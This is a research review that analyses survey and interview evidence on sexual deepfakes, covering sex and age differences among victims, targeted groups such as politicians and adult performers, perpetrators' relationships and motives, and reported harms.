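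Celebrities and repeat appearances show that the two methods measure different things, and so do the totals. The ten countries have more than 500 million adults, so the 1.2% who reported a deepfake video of themselves correspond to over six million people. In the same year, Security Hero found fewer than 100,000 deepfake videos. The gap could exist because nearly all such videos stay off the sites that researchers search, or because many respondents were wrong about having been in one. Both are probably true to some extent.

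**Women may be less likely to find out.** Umbach and colleagues raise this possibility because some men share images of women privately to bond with other men or show off, and the women never hear about it. Suppose that three-quarters of the people in deepfake videos were women, in line with what the deepfake makers in Thorn's survey said. For 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women to report being in one, men would have to learn about the video about seven times as often as women. Even if every man found out, only about one woman in seven could have, which is possible but extreme.

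Threats provide a better test because a person who receives one always knows. Men were about twice as likely as women to report a threat to share a deepfake video. If the sex difference came only from women not knowing they had been targeted, it should vanish or reverse for threats, so something else must be raising the men's figure.

**Men may be more exposed to sextortion.** Criminals who want money often target young men, and if the victim pays or the criminal moves on, the fake may never go online. These men would then appear in surveys but not in counts of deepfakes found online. Men are 0.9 percentage points more likely than women to report having had a deepfake video made of them and 0.8 points more likely to report being threatened with one, so the same group of blackmailed men could account for both gaps.

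If anonymous scammers were behind men's higher figures, men should name strangers as perpetrators more often than women do. The main difficulty with this explanation is that Umbach and colleagues found no such difference. Women more often named a current partner and men more often named a work colleague, and these were the only differences by sex they found in the victim's relationship to the perpetrator. However, they asked about each person's most significant experience of any image-based abuse, so a different pattern among the few deepfake cases could easily go undetected. RMIT University also points out that a partner or former partner is the most common perpetrator of sextortion in general.

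**Some men may be reporting jokes.** Men were more likely than women to say they were fine with what had happened, or found it funny, sexy or flattering. "We're all army boys who were having a laugh," one Australian man in his fifties or early sixties wrote. He did not say whether the picture was altered, and it may well have been a real photograph. If many men have friends who put their faces on nude bodies as a prank, the men's rate really is higher, but many of these incidents would be much less serious than what women report. Male victims named a work colleague more often than female victims did, which gives this explanation some support. But the share was only 4.4% (1.5% for women), and no published table shows how the men with altered images felt about them.

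**Men may recognise deepfakes more often.** In the ten-country survey, they were nearly twice as likely as women to call themselves quite familiar with deepfake pornography. The deepfake figures exclude people who weren't sure what kind of video it was, so this difference in familiarity could widen the gap for deepfake videos. It can't have caused the gap for altered images, because that question didn't use the word "deepfake".

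**Careless or false answers** could also explain the gap. If 0.5% of both men and women were true victims, another 1.1% of men and 0.2% of women ticking yes by mistake or for fun would be enough to produce the published result.

About 1.5% of men said they had made a deepfake video of someone, and 1.6% said someone had made one of them. For women, the figures were 0.6% and 0.7%. The rates of making and receiving threats match almost as closely. These matches are suspicious because there is no obvious reason for makers and victims to be equally common within each sex, particularly if one maker can target many people. This pattern would appear if some respondents answered yes to everything.

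The sextortion results are similar. Of those who admitted threatening to share someone's intimate images, 85.2% had been victims themselves, compared with 14.5% of all respondents. Nicola Henry, who led the research, suggests that people may retaliate in kind. Retaliation probably explains some of the overlap, but careless answering would also produce overlap.

One argument against careless answers as a full explanation is that a man who ticks every box also reports that someone photographed him and shared his images, yet men and women had almost the same rates for those two items. Carelessness could still explain everything if women's true rates on these items were higher than men's by about as much as careless answers inflated men's rates. That isn't far-fetched, since Umbach and colleagues cite earlier national surveys in Australia and the United States in which more women than men had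 their images shared.

Women are probably the majority of people in sexual deepfakes, including people who aren't famous. Makers' answers in Thorn's survey, the design of tools such as DeepNude and the posts on Reddit all suggest this, though each is weak evidence on its own. The surveys give good reason to think that men and boys are a substantial minority, whom the online counts miss almost entirely. But the surveys don't establish that men are targeted more than women. The rate men reported for deepfake videos is higher than women's by nine people per thousand, and sextortion and wrong answers together could plausibly account for the whole difference.

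### A question that could separate the explanations

None of these surveys reported how victims learned about the image. Asking victims this would help distinguish between the explanations, because each predicts different answers.

| Explanation | Expected answers |
|---|---|
| Women less often find out | Women mostly heard from a third person or came across the image by accident, seldom from the maker |
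| Sextortion | Men mostly received the image, or a claim that it existed, together with a demand |
| Jokes among friends | Men mostly saw it because the person who made it showed them |
| Careless answers | Answers contradict earlier ones, such as reporting a threat but having found the image by chance |

Researchers would have to publish the answers separately for women and men, and for altered images alone. They could also ask about something that can't have happened to anyone and use the share of each sex who say yes to estimate false answers directly.

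Victims who never found out about the images can't answer these questions, so the test also requires asking makers how many women and men they have made images of. Thorn surveyed too few makers for this, but the roughly 170 people who admitted making a deepfake video in the ten-country survey would have been enough to estimate the share of women among their targets to within about seven percentage points.

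## Age, sexuality, disability, ethnicity and occupation

Younger adults and LGBTQ+ adults report far more image-based sexual abuse than other adults. The pattern for sexual deepfakes alone is less certain, because most surveys found too few deepfake victims to compare small groups. General surveys also include very few politicians, teachers or adult performers.

### Age

In the ten-country survey, about a third of adults under 35 had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse since turning 18, compared with 13.5% of those aged 65 or over.

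| Age | Any image-based sexual abuse since turning 18 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 32.7% | 29.0% to 36.4% |
| 25–34 | 33.0% | 29.8% to 36.3% |
| 35–49 | 19.7% | 17.5% to 22.0% |
| 50–64 | 13.4% | 11.9% to 15.1% |
| 65 and over | 13.5% | 12.6% to 14.4% |

Umbach and colleagues calculated that people under 35 were 2.09 times as likely to report abuse as people aged 35 or over. The gap in risk per year must be wider, because the question covered three years of a 21-year-old's life and 52 years of a 70-year-old's, though hardly anyone had a camera phone for most of those 52 years.

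These percentages cover all five acts in the survey, and only about a third of the victims (8.0% of respondents, out of the 22.6% who were victims of any act) reported a digitally altered image. Younger people were probably more likely to report altered images too. If the rate were 8.0% at every age, 59% of victims aged 65 or over would have reported an altered image, compared with only 24% of those under 35, which is hard to believe. The earlier survey of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also found that younger people were more likely to report altered images.

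The age gap could be quite different in size for deepfakes. Umbach and colleagues link young people's higher risk to the start of sexual relationships and to early use of smartphones and social media, which give people more occasions to take, swap and leak real pictures. A deepfake requires only an ordinary photo, so the risk could be more even across ages. It could also be even more concentrated among the young, if makers mostly choose people their own age. The ten-country figures are a fair guide to which age groups face more risk, but not to how much more.

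### Friends and classmates

Teenage victims often have friends who are also victims. In the Australian survey, 39.7% of teenagers with a friend who had experienced online sexual abuse had experienced it themselves, 2.7 times the rate in the whole sample. ICMEC Australia reports that 29.6% of teenagers with a friend who had experienced online sexual abuse involving AI had also experienced it, about 13 times the whole-sample rate of about 2.2%. The AI cases include sexual approaches by adults who used AI, as well as images.

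The 29.6% is only about 14 of 48 teenagers, with a confidence interval of 15.5% to 43.6%. The pattern could also have other explanations. Victims may be more likely to hear about a friend's experience because they have talked about their own, and a teenager who recognised AI in one case may recognise it more easily in another. Careless respondents who answered yes to both questions would also raise the figure. If five of the 14 had done so, excluding them would lower it to about 21%.

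ICMEC Australia concludes that when one case is discovered, there is about a one-in-three chance that another person in the friend group is also a victim. But the percentages are for a single friend of a victim, so the chance that at least one other person in a group of five or six is a victim should be higher.

Some of this clustering probably comes from incidents in which one or a few people target many classmates. Fowler describes a case in Iowa, first reported by the *Wall Street Journal*, in which boys used an "undressing" website on about 50 classmates. More than 30 girls were targets in the Westfield case. In Common Sense Media's survey, nearly one in five teenagers had made AI sexual content or knew someone who had, and almost two-thirds of that group said the images involved a friend, an ex or a classmate.

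But incidents as large as the one in Iowa can't account for most of the victims in the surveys. Fifty targets are 5% of a school of 1,000 pupils, so the average school would need more than one such incident to reach Thorn's national figure of 6% through large incidents alone. Smaller incidents, perhaps with one or two targets, must account for many of the victims, unless many of the survey answers are wrong. Incidents aimed at girls also don't explain the boys' answers.

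National surveys can't show how unevenly the victims are spread among schools. Thorn's 1,200 respondents came from across the United States, so few of them could have attended the same school. To measure the spread, researchers would have to survey every pupil in a random selection of schools.

### Sexuality

In the ten-country survey, 38.5% of LGBTQ+ adults reported image-based sexual abuse, nearly twice the 20.5% rate among other adults. The confidence interval for the ratio is 1.69 to 2.10, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The 1,675 LGBTQ+ respondents included people who identified as gay, lesbian, bisexual, transgender or non-binary, and most of those who described themselves in another way, such as pansexual. The rates for LGBTQ+ men (38.5%) and women (39.8%) were almost the same.

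Age explains some of the difference, because younger people are more likely to identify as LGBTQ+, but it can't explain all of it. If sexuality made no difference and every LGBTQ+ respondent were under 35, their rate would be about 33%. If half were under 35, it would be about 24%.

Careless answers may slightly raise the abuse rate among LGBTQ+ respondents, because people who click at random are more likely than careful respondents to end up in a small category. Suppose that 1% of all respondents clicked at random and half of those ended up in the LGBTQ+ group, making up 5% of it. Even if all of them reported abuse, they would raise the group's rate by only about four percentage points.

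Umbach and colleagues suggest three reasons for the higher rate: discrimination, greater use of online dating and social media, and the use of intimate images to reveal someone's sexuality. A fake could be used that way as effectively as a real photograph. The earlier three-country survey found that sexual minorities were more likely to report digitally altered images in particular, so they are probably more likely to report deepfakes too.

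The size of the difference for deepfakes is harder to establish. At the average rate of 2.2% for deepfake videos, the LGBTQ+ group would contain about 37 victims across all ten countries, too few to compare countries or to analyze gay, bisexual and transgender people separately. Separating them may matter, because an American study by Ruvalcaba and Eaton found that bisexual women were more likely than any other group to experience image-based sexual abuse. Umbach and colleagues did not distinguish bisexual from gay and lesbian respondents. Their 93 non-binary respondents would include about seven people with an altered image at the average rate for altered images.

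### Disability and ethnicity

Much less is known about disability and ethnicity. The three-country survey found that people with a disability were more likely to report digitally altered images of themselves. Most of those images were probably edited by hand, so the result can't be used to estimate how much more often people with disabilities are targeted with deepfakes today.

Umbach and colleagues cite studies in which Indigenous, Black and other minority respondents were more likely than others to say that someone had shared intimate images of them. Other studies found a similar pattern for threats and secret filming. In summarizing the research on altered images, they list men, younger people, people with a disability and sexual minorities as the groups at higher risk, but report no finding on ethnicity. Since deepfakes don't depend on real intimate pictures, the results for other forms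 of abuse may not apply to them.

Lazard and colleagues call for research on how ethnicity, sexuality, disability and class combine with gender in deepfake victims' experiences. In *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, Mahr (2026) similarly finds little analysis of how racism, homophobia and transphobia affect who is targeted.

The main obstacle is sample size. A survey like Thorn's would include about 60 members of a group that makes up 5% of the population, and about four of them would be victims if the rate were 6%. A survey would need about 240 members of the group, and therefore about 4,700 respondents in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the group's true rate was twice everyone else's. Recruiting extra members of the group and giving their answers less weight in the national total would cost less. Flynn and colleagues interviewed only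 15 victims, which is too few to compare groups.

### Women in politics, journalism and activism

*Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6% of 641 surveyed women in public life, from 119 countries, said they had been targets of "deepfakes or manipulated images/video". The answers were collected for UN Women between August and November 2025.

| Role | Women who answered | Share reporting deepfakes or manipulated images | Number of women |
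|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists and media workers | 353 | 4.5% | About 16 |
| Human rights defenders and activists | 347 | 8.4% | About 29 |
| Writers and other public communicators | 124 | 9.7% | About 12 |

The gap between journalists and public communicators could be due to chance because it is based on so few women. The sample is also unrepresentative. UN Women and its partners distributed the questionnaire through their own networks and groups concerned with journalists' safety, and asked people to pass it on. Women who had suffered abuse had more reason to answer. Posetti and colleagues say the results are not generalisable.

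The question didn't specify sexual images either, so a journalist shown taking a bribe in a fake video should also have ticked the box. The 6% is therefore not a rate of sexual deepfakes, and its similarity to the 7% found among ordinary adults doesn't show whether public life raises the risk.

UN Women Australia's *Seven in ten women human rights defenders, activists and journalists* gives a higher figure from the same project, close to one in four. That figure covers all AI-assisted online violence, and most of the women included did not report a deepfake or manipulated picture.

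The best evidence on politicians comes from searches for their names. Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026) reports that a study of explicit deepfake sites found 138 women politicians in the EU, and that women were targeted far more often than men. Such counts may include people with no surviving image. When Shultz and colleagues searched for members of the European Parliament, 50 had hits, but only eight of those had live manipulated imagery.

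YAC News' *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026) gives a US figure of 83 congresswomen, which would be more than half of the women in Congress. YAC News is openly partisan, so the figure needs a better source before anyone relies on it.

The difference between women and men in parliament helps to test the common explanation that perpetrators choose public figures because they are well known and pictures of them are easy to find. Male members also have official portraits and appear on television. Mahr argues that visibility and the supply of images are superficial explanations, and that deepfakes are a way to punish outspoken women. One of her examples is the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub. A fabricated pornographic video of Ayyub circulated in 2018 in retaliation for her activism. This single case fits the argument well, but many deepfakes of famous women may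 have nothing to do with their opinions.

Entertainers still seem to be a large share of the people on dedicated sites. In September 2026 the Manhattan District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized 12 sites with AI-generated videos of more than 1,200 people, many of them celebrities (Greig, 2026, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*). Investigators of these sites also come across private victims. Bragg knew of domestic violence cases in which partners had threatened to release deepfakes.

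### Teachers and online creators

Teachers are an obvious group to study, because hundreds of pupils know each of them and schools often publish their portraits. The general surveys give no separate figure for them and include too few of them for a precise one. If teachers are about 2% of adults, the 2026 survey of more than 7,200 people included around 140 of them, about ten of whom would be victims at the average rate. The margin of error would be about four percentage points, too wide to tell whether teaching raises the risk. A survey of teachers alone, sampled from a union's or education ministry's records, would give a much more precise estimate.

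Streamers and other online creators are in a similar position. The closest figure is 9.7% for writers and other public communicators in the UN Women survey, a category that includes content creators and influencers. That figure represents about 12 women and covers non-sexual fakes. Creators publish more material than most people, and a streamer may have hundreds of hours of video online showing her face from many angles.

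KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, interviewed two creators who have been working on a remedy. Zander has not been a target but has friends who have, none of whom make explicit content. Morgan comes from the pornography industry and has seen fellow performers affected. Their accounts confirm that sexual deepfakes affect both creators who make explicit content and those who don't, but they don't show how often.

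### Adult performers

The best-known kind of deepfake puts one woman's face on another woman's body in a real pornographic scene, usually without the consent of either. Zong (2019) recounts one case in *In Our Own Image*. Someone put the singer Selena Gomez's face on a video of the adult performer Raquel Roper, who objected that it turned her work into something she didn't want it to be. 404 Media's *Laws About Deepfakes Can’t Leave Sex Workers Behind* points out that every deepfake involves at least two people. A scene with a partner involves a third, whose face may still be visible.

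Whether the performer is a victim depends partly on consent. She agreed to perform the scene and to its sale, but not to the use of her body in the abuse of another woman. The wrong done to her can be seen as closer to a breach of copyright or contract, because viewers see nothing of her body that she had not chosen to show. But agreeing to one use of an image does not mean agreeing to others. A man who forwards a nude picture that his girlfriend willingly sent him, for example, is committing image-based sexual abuse.

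The comparison is limited because the girlfriend's picture was private, while the performer's scene was already on sale. The performer loses control over the use of her body, but little or no privacy.

The performer whose body appears in a deepfake is also hard to identify because the software has removed her face, and the usual definition of a sexual deepfake requires an identifiable person. She may recognise the scene, and fans may know her by a tattoo or the set, but most viewers will not connect the video with her. Her family and employer are therefore unlikely to confront her about it, whereas those of the woman whose face appears might.

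It seems right to call a performer a victim of image-based sexual abuse when someone alters and shares sexual footage of her without permission. She is a victim of a deepfake of herself only if people can recognise her in it.

MIT Technology Review reported in May 2026 that deepfake makers no longer necessarily take a performer's body directly from a video, at least not in an identifiable way. Instead, AI models learn how bodies look and move from performers' images. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* explains that a nudify tool remixes what it has learned from large numbers of nude photos to fit the face and outline in the picture. Thousands of people may each have contributed very slightly to one fake nude. They can reasonably demand payment or the right to refuse, but counting all of them as victims of each image would make the number of victims meaningless.

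Performers can also be the main target. MIT Technology Review reports that people can now use software to re-create a performer's whole likeness and show her in sex acts she would refuse to do, or use the double to defraud her fans. This is fully a sexual deepfake because both the face and the body are recognisably hers, even if she has consented to other explicit work. AlgorithmWatch adds that fake nudes of sex workers give people for free what those workers sell.

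No one seems to have estimated how many performers any of this has happened to. In the most relevant study, *Deepfakes and Sex Work*, Varen gathered sex workers' experiences for the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance and examined the technology's possible benefits as well as its harms. General surveys would miss many performers even if enough took part. The ten-country survey's question about altered images concerned pictures that represent the respondent. Roper's video represented Selena Gomez, so a performer in Roper's position could reasonably answer no. She might instead tick the item on sharing sexual images without permission, and the survey would then count her as a victim of an ordinary leak.

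## Who makes the images and why

Most victims of image-based sexual abuse know the perpetrator, who is often a current or former partner. The more limited evidence on sexual deepfakes suggests the same, but perpetrators also include strangers who want money and forum members who have never met the victim. In a 2026 survey of Australia, Britain and the United States, about 3% of adults admitted making, sharing or threatening to share a sexual deepfake. Their most common reasons were trying out the technology, showing off and making people laugh.

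### How perpetrators know their victims

In the ten-country survey, 3,189 people had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse. Umbach and colleagues asked them who the perpetrator was in their most significant experience. Most knew the perpetrator, and almost half named a current or former partner. Women named a current partner more often than men did (23.6% vs. 15.2%). LGBTQ+ victims and other victims gave similar answers.

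These figures cover all image-based sexual abuse, including secret filming and leaks of real photos, and the pattern for deepfakes could differ. Partners are more likely than classmates or strangers to have real intimate pictures of the victim, but a deepfake requires only an ordinary photo, so partners probably make up a smaller share of deepfake perpetrators. The question's wording also raises partners' share, because someone whose ex-husband leaked a real photo will probably find that more significant than a stranger's crude fake.

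The evidence on deepfakes alone is mixed. Flynn and colleagues found more friends and strangers among the perpetrators, and fewer partners, than earlier research on image-based abuse had. But they interviewed only 25 people and warn that their recruitment method may explain the difference. In the much larger 2026 survey, perpetrators of deepfake abuse most often said they had targeted a current or former sexual partner, according to PsyPost. This suggests that partners remain the most common perpetrators even when no real intimate image is needed.

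The perpetrator can also be connected to the victim through someone else. Döring and Le quote a Reddit post from a woman who discovered that her boyfriend was making deepfake pornography of her friends and family. The women in such images would probably describe the perpetrator as a friend's boyfriend or an in-law, and some surveys have no category for that.

American teenagers' answers also suggest that most makers use people they know. In a Common Sense Media survey, 63% of teenagers who had made AI sexual content or knew someone who had said it showed "themselves or people they know". That figure includes content showing only themselves, so the share showing other people they know is lower. It also includes second-hand knowledge, so one boy who made fakes of his classmates could account for several friends' answers.

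Most perpetrators are men. Victims in the ten-country survey said the perpetrator was a man in 56.6% of cases and a woman in 30.5%, while 6.9% were unsure. Roughly seven in ten people in the same survey who admitted making a deepfake video were men. The ratio is almost the same among American teenagers, with 11% of boys and 4% of girls having made AI sexual content.

### How many people admit to it

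*AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3.2% of 7,231 respondents said they had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake. The figure probably comes from the same survey as the 7% victimization figure. If so, about two respondents reported being victims for every one who reported being a perpetrator, which would make sense if many perpetrators target more than one person.

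The share of respondents who admitted to the abuse was 6.1% in Britain, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States. With about 2,400 respondents in each country, chance can't explain the difference between Britain and the United States. The simple average of the three rates is 4.1%, but weighting them by adult population gives 3.2%, which mostly reflects the United States. Roughly 290 respondents must have admitted to the abuse, twelve times the number of makers in Thorn's survey of young people.

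Other surveys asked different questions.

| Survey | Respondents | What they admitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2022) | 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the UK | Making, sharing or threatening to share any digitally altered sexual image | About 8% |
| Umbach and colleagues, ten countries | 16,693 adults | Making, sharing or threatening to share a deepfake video | 1.8% |
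| Umbach and colleagues, 2026 | 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the US | Making, sharing or threatening to share an AI image or video | 3.2% |
| Thorn | 1,200 Americans aged 13–20 | Making a deepfake nude of someone else | 2% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,314 Americans aged 13–17 | Making any AI sexual content | 8% |

The highest adult figure includes hand-edited images, and the lowest leaves out still images. The 2026 survey also leaves out some of the most serious cases, because its question on sharing covered only images of people over 18.

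According to PsyPost, men, younger people, non-white respondents and people with a disability were more likely to admit to the abuse. The difference between white and non-white respondents in Britain disappeared after Umbach and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. Men, younger people and people with a disability also report more altered images of themselves. As with sextortion, retaliation or careless answers could explain this overlap. Social circles in which people make fakes of one another could also explain it. Some perpetrators will not admit to something that may be a crime, even in an anonymous survey.

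#### Why two surveys of American teenagers disagree

Common Sense Media's 8% is four times Thorn's 2%. The gap is too wide to be chance, and the main reason for it is that the surveys asked different questions. Thorn asked young people whether they had used technology to make deepfake nudes of another person. Common Sense Media asked whether they had made AI sexual content, which includes pictures of themselves or invented people and pictures that stop short of nudity.

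The questions may not explain the whole gap. If 63% of the teenagers who had made such content depicted themselves or people they knew, that would be about 5% of all teenagers. To reduce that to Thorn's 2%, at least three in five of them must have used only their own picture or made something that Thorn's respondents would not have called a nude. That is possible, but that share seems high.

Two other differences probably contribute. Common Sense Media ran its survey a year later, when the tools were more common. Its question was also easier to answer honestly, since asking about "AI sexual content" sounds less accusatory than asking about deepfake nudes of someone else. Only 31% of the 13- to 17-year-olds in Thorn's sample had heard the term "deepfake nudes". Thorn's figure is closer to a measure of perpetration, but it is probably low for teenagers today. Common Sense Media's 8% does not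 measure the share of teenagers who have made sexual deepfakes of others.

#### People who only look

Far more people view sexual deepfakes than make them. In the 2026 survey, 18% of adults (29% of men and 8% of women) had deliberately viewed AI-generated sexual images of celebrities, influencers or ordinary people. That is between five and six viewers for every admitted perpetrator. Some of the images may have been made with consent, so 18% is an upper estimate of the share who viewed abusive ones.

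Curiosity was the most common reason for viewing, followed by sexual gratification and amusement. Men were more likely to report feeling amused or aroused, while women were more likely to report empathy for the person shown and disgust at whoever made the image. Viewers are not usually defined as perpetrators, but they are a large audience for perpetrators who want attention.

### The reasons perpetrators give

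People who had made sexual deepfakes most often told Umbach and colleagues that they wanted to experiment with the technology or were showing off. Those who had shared them most often said it was for fun or as a joke. Destroying the person's reputation was a motive for 22% of makers and 26% of sharers, and money was a motive for 12% of makers and 20% of sharers. The true shares for malice are probably higher, because people are less willing to admit that they meant harm than that they were joking.

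People who had shared fakes were more likely to say they had shared images of men (56%) than of women (41%), whereas 74% of the makers in Thorn's small sample had targeted girls or women. Jokes may help explain the difference, because a prank on a friend works only if other people see it, while a man who makes fakes for his own gratification may never show them to anyone. The sharing figures also count each sharer once, however many people that sharer targeted. Women could therefore still be the majority of people in sexual deepfakes, but these figures strengthen the evidence that men are a substantial minority.

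The interviews with ten Australian perpetrators give a fuller account of these motives. The eight men and two women were aged 22 to 53. All ten had both made and shared sexual deepfakes, and one had also threatened to share them. Seven had also abused someone with real images.

**Curiosity** was mostly about the technology. "You just want to see what's possible," said one participant, who described feeling powerful at having managed it. Curiosity was especially common among participants over 35, who had grown up without such tools. One man used AI at work and wanted to see what else it could do. None of the 15 victims Flynn and colleagues interviewed mentioned curiosity as a motive, perhaps because an image made on a whim looks just as deliberate to the person in it.

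**Jokes among friends** often targeted men. One participant made images of male friends having sex with other men for their stag parties, and had some printed on T-shirts. Another made fakes of a friend whom the group already teased for "acting a bit gay". A third said his friends treated his real photographs of women as trophies, but admired his fakes for the skill involved. Flynn and colleagues connect these accounts with male peer support theory, the idea that some men come to see abuse as normal because their friends reward it.

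**Revenge** appeared as a motive only where there was a relationship, a former relationship or a rejected advance. A man whose partner had cheated on him set up false profiles in the partner's name on three dating apps and put fake nudes in the profiles' private folders. "So, he deserved this," the man said. After his relationship with an employee ended, another man shared images of her in chat groups connected with their workplace and in one that included her adult daughter. Young people's motives for revenge may be broader. A 14-year-old boy told Thorn that he had made a deepfake to get revenge on someone who had bullied him.

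Most of the ten participants had given little thought to the person in the image. One belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and shared pictures of a member's ex-girlfriend, taken from her account on a subscription site. A few members objected, but the rest decided it was acceptable because she had put the pictures online herself. "We didn't really care," he said. Another participant thought a fake was harmful only if the maker was malicious and tried to make it look real. The man who had targeted his employee described the images as art.

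Criminologists call such excuses techniques of neutralization, by which people who know that something is wrong explain why their own case is an exception. *Image-based abuse perp motivations*, a study by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found the same habits in interviews with 16 perpetrators, who showed little remorse and tended to blame the victim. The men who wanted revenge were not indifferent, however, and the one who had targeted his employee said he had been fully aware of the harm he might cause.

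#### How much ease of use matters

Nearly everyone who has talked to researchers about making these images says it was easy. One of the Australian perpetrators was surprised by how simple it was and found it "quite scary". A 17-year-old in one of Common Sense Media's focus groups said there were no hurdles. In Thorn's survey, 70% of the makers had got the software from their phone's app store.

These remarks can't show that ease causes the abuse, because researchers did not ask people who considered making a deepfake and gave up. Better evidence comes from the 2026 survey, in which 3.2% of adults had made, shared or threatened to share images altered with AI, compared with only 1.4% for images altered without it. If effort made no difference, one would expect the second figure to be higher, because ordinary photo editors have existed for decades and AI tools for only a few years. Some respondents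 may have been wrong about which kind of software was involved, but only 0.5% said they were unsure.

Ease of use alone probably doesn't explain why people make sexual deepfakes. Seven of the ten interviewed perpetrators had also abused people with real images, and AI had not made that any easier. All ten shared the fakes, which is a separate decision from making them. Flynn and colleagues conclude that curiosity was rarely the only motive. But their sample may have missed people who were only curious, since someone who made one image, looked at it and deleted it might not think of himself as a perpetrator.

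Another factor is that little seemed to happen to perpetrators. None of the ten had faced legal consequences, and only one said that his victim had threatened to go to the police. *There is nothing fake about the harm* reports that perpetrators also felt anonymous and less accountable. Australia was debating a federal law against sharing sexual deepfakes at the time, so people with more to fear may have avoided the study.

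### Four types of perpetrator

The surveys and interviews describe at least four types of perpetrator, who differ in how they know the victim and what they want from the image. Developers could use these types to design test scenarios, but the evidence is much better for some types than for others.

The evidence is strongest for **partners and ex-partners**, whom victims of image-based abuse and perpetrators of deepfake abuse both name most often. In the interviews, the motive is clearly to punish or control someone who has left. One woman said that her ex-partner's fakes continued his abuse and that he meant to humiliate her in front of her family. The evidence lacks a figure for the share of deepfake victims whose perpetrator was a partner. It is also unclear how often partners make deepfakes when they already have real pictures. A fake might add to real pictures, for example by showing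 a sex act that never took place, or it might substitute for pictures that the victim never sent.

**Classmates and colleagues** appear in many reported incidents. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of nearly 90 schools in 28 countries that have reported pupils making fake nudes of classmates since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims. That is about seven victims per school, although one case involved more than 60. The count includes only known incidents, which are probably larger than average. In Thorn's survey, 30% of people who had made sexual deepfakes had shared them with peers at school.

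The motives of these young perpetrators are much less clear. Thorn's 24 makers mentioned sexual curiosity, pleasure, revenge and pressure from friends, but the sample is too small to show which is most common. The Australian interviews included only adults. Common Sense Media combined friends, exes and classmates in a single figure, which doesn't distinguish boys who target an ex-girlfriend from boys who target girls they barely know. There is even less evidence about adult colleagues, mainly a few interviews, including a victim's account of a colleague whose romantic interest she had not returned. The ten-country survey's figures on colleagues cover all image-based abuse, not only deepfakes.

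Almost all the evidence about **strangers who want money** comes from their victims. Four of the 15 victims in the Australian study had met someone online and later received demands for money with a threat to release sexual deepfakes. In one case the contact had been a friendly video call with no sexual content. A man who refused to pay found that the blackmailer had sent a fake to at least one of his friends. Umbach and colleagues also cite an analysis of Reddit posts in which strangers more often made threats to get money, while partners and ex-partners more often made other kinds of threats.

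No perpetrator in the interviews said that he had done it for money. But people who run blackmail schemes, some of them in organised groups, are unlikely to join a survey panel or agree to an interview, and they may live in countries that the surveys do not cover. Henry (2024), in *Sextortion*, found that 14.5% of adults in the ten countries had received a threat to release intimate images and 4.8% had made one. The gap could mean that a small number of people threaten many others, or that perpetrators are less willing to answer. Some makers and sharers told Umbach and colleagues that they wanted financial gain, but some of them may have sold images instead of blackmailing anyone. A threat also doesn't prove that an image exists. In the 2026 survey, 0.3% of adults admitted threatening to share altered images that they didn't have.

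**Anonymous requesters** ask other people on a forum to make the image. Medeiros and colleagues collected 282,154 comments from 4chan, a message board where users are anonymous by default, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities, from June to November 2025. They classified the posts by the poster's role and found that requesting was separate from making images, teaching newcomers or advertising products. Some users later began making images, and people who taught others were linked to 56.3% of those cases.

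Such data show what people ask for, but very little about who they are. Only about 4% of the 4chan comments came from named users, so a hundred requests could come from a hundred people or from ten. Celebrities are clearly common targets, since forum members shared material designed for making fakes of 141 famous women. Medeiros and colleagues also labelled posts about private individuals, but an anonymous post rarely shows how the requester knows the person.

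The forum itself may be part of the motive. *Doing Gender*, which covers image-based abuse in general, describes sharing abusive images online as a ritual that gives members status and holds the group together. Laws seem to do little to deter these groups. Medeiros and colleagues report that many forum members knew about the relevant laws but did not worry about them. Research cited in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* found that a new American regulation had not reduced activity on three forums where people make such images.

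Surveys of perpetrators almost entirely miss people who get someone else to make a deepfake, because their questions cover making, sharing and threatening. A man who gets a stranger to make a deepfake of his neighbour and keeps it to himself could truthfully answer no to all three. Researchers could close this gap by also asking whether people have ever asked or paid someone else to make one.

The same person can belong to more than one type. The online group that edited pictures of a member's ex-girlfriend involved a former partner but also worked like a forum, and a requester may be a classmate or an ex. Friends who make a fake as a prank don't fit any of the four types well, and neither do people who make images for private gratification and show them to nobody, as 27% of the makers in Thorn's survey said they had done. Researchers know least about this last group, because victims seldom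 learn of them and all ten perpetrators in the interviews had shared their images.

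## What the abuse does to victims

Most people who experience image-based sexual abuse say it harmed them, and women report more harm than men, but the surveys behind these findings combine real and fake images. The evidence on sexual deepfakes alone comes mostly from interviews with small groups of victims, who describe anxiety, shame, worries about work and fear for their safety. Many also had to persuade other people that the image was fake, or expected that they would.

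### How many victims report harm

Umbach and colleagues asked the 3,189 victims in the ten-country survey what harm their most significant experience had done. Of these victims, 61.4% reported at least one harm, and 33.4% reported harm to their mental health, the most common answer. Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report mental harm (confidence interval 1.40 to 2.04). Since there were about as many male as female victims, this implies that roughly 42% of women and 25% of men reported it. Women were also 1.55 times as likely to say the abuse had damaged an intimate relationship. LGBTQ+ victims reported physical health problems more often than other victims (19.7% versus 11.7%).

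Annoyance and anger were the most common feelings. Women more often reported humiliation, sadness and fear, while some victims, more often men, were indifferent or amused. The list of harms had no option for "no impact", so unaffected people had to choose "other" and explain. About 200 did so, accounting for three-quarters of the 274 written answers that the team coded. Some unaffected people may have ticked a minor harm instead, which would make the 61.4% figure for harm slightly too high. An earlier study that Umbach and colleagues cite found a similar split, with 61.1% of 957 victims reporting negative feelings and 38.9% neutral or positive ones.

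The percentages also describe only the worst thing that happened to each victim. About six in ten victims had experienced at least two kinds of image-based abuse (13.9% of all respondents, compared with 22.6% who had experienced any), so a typical incident probably does less harm than the ones these percentages describe.

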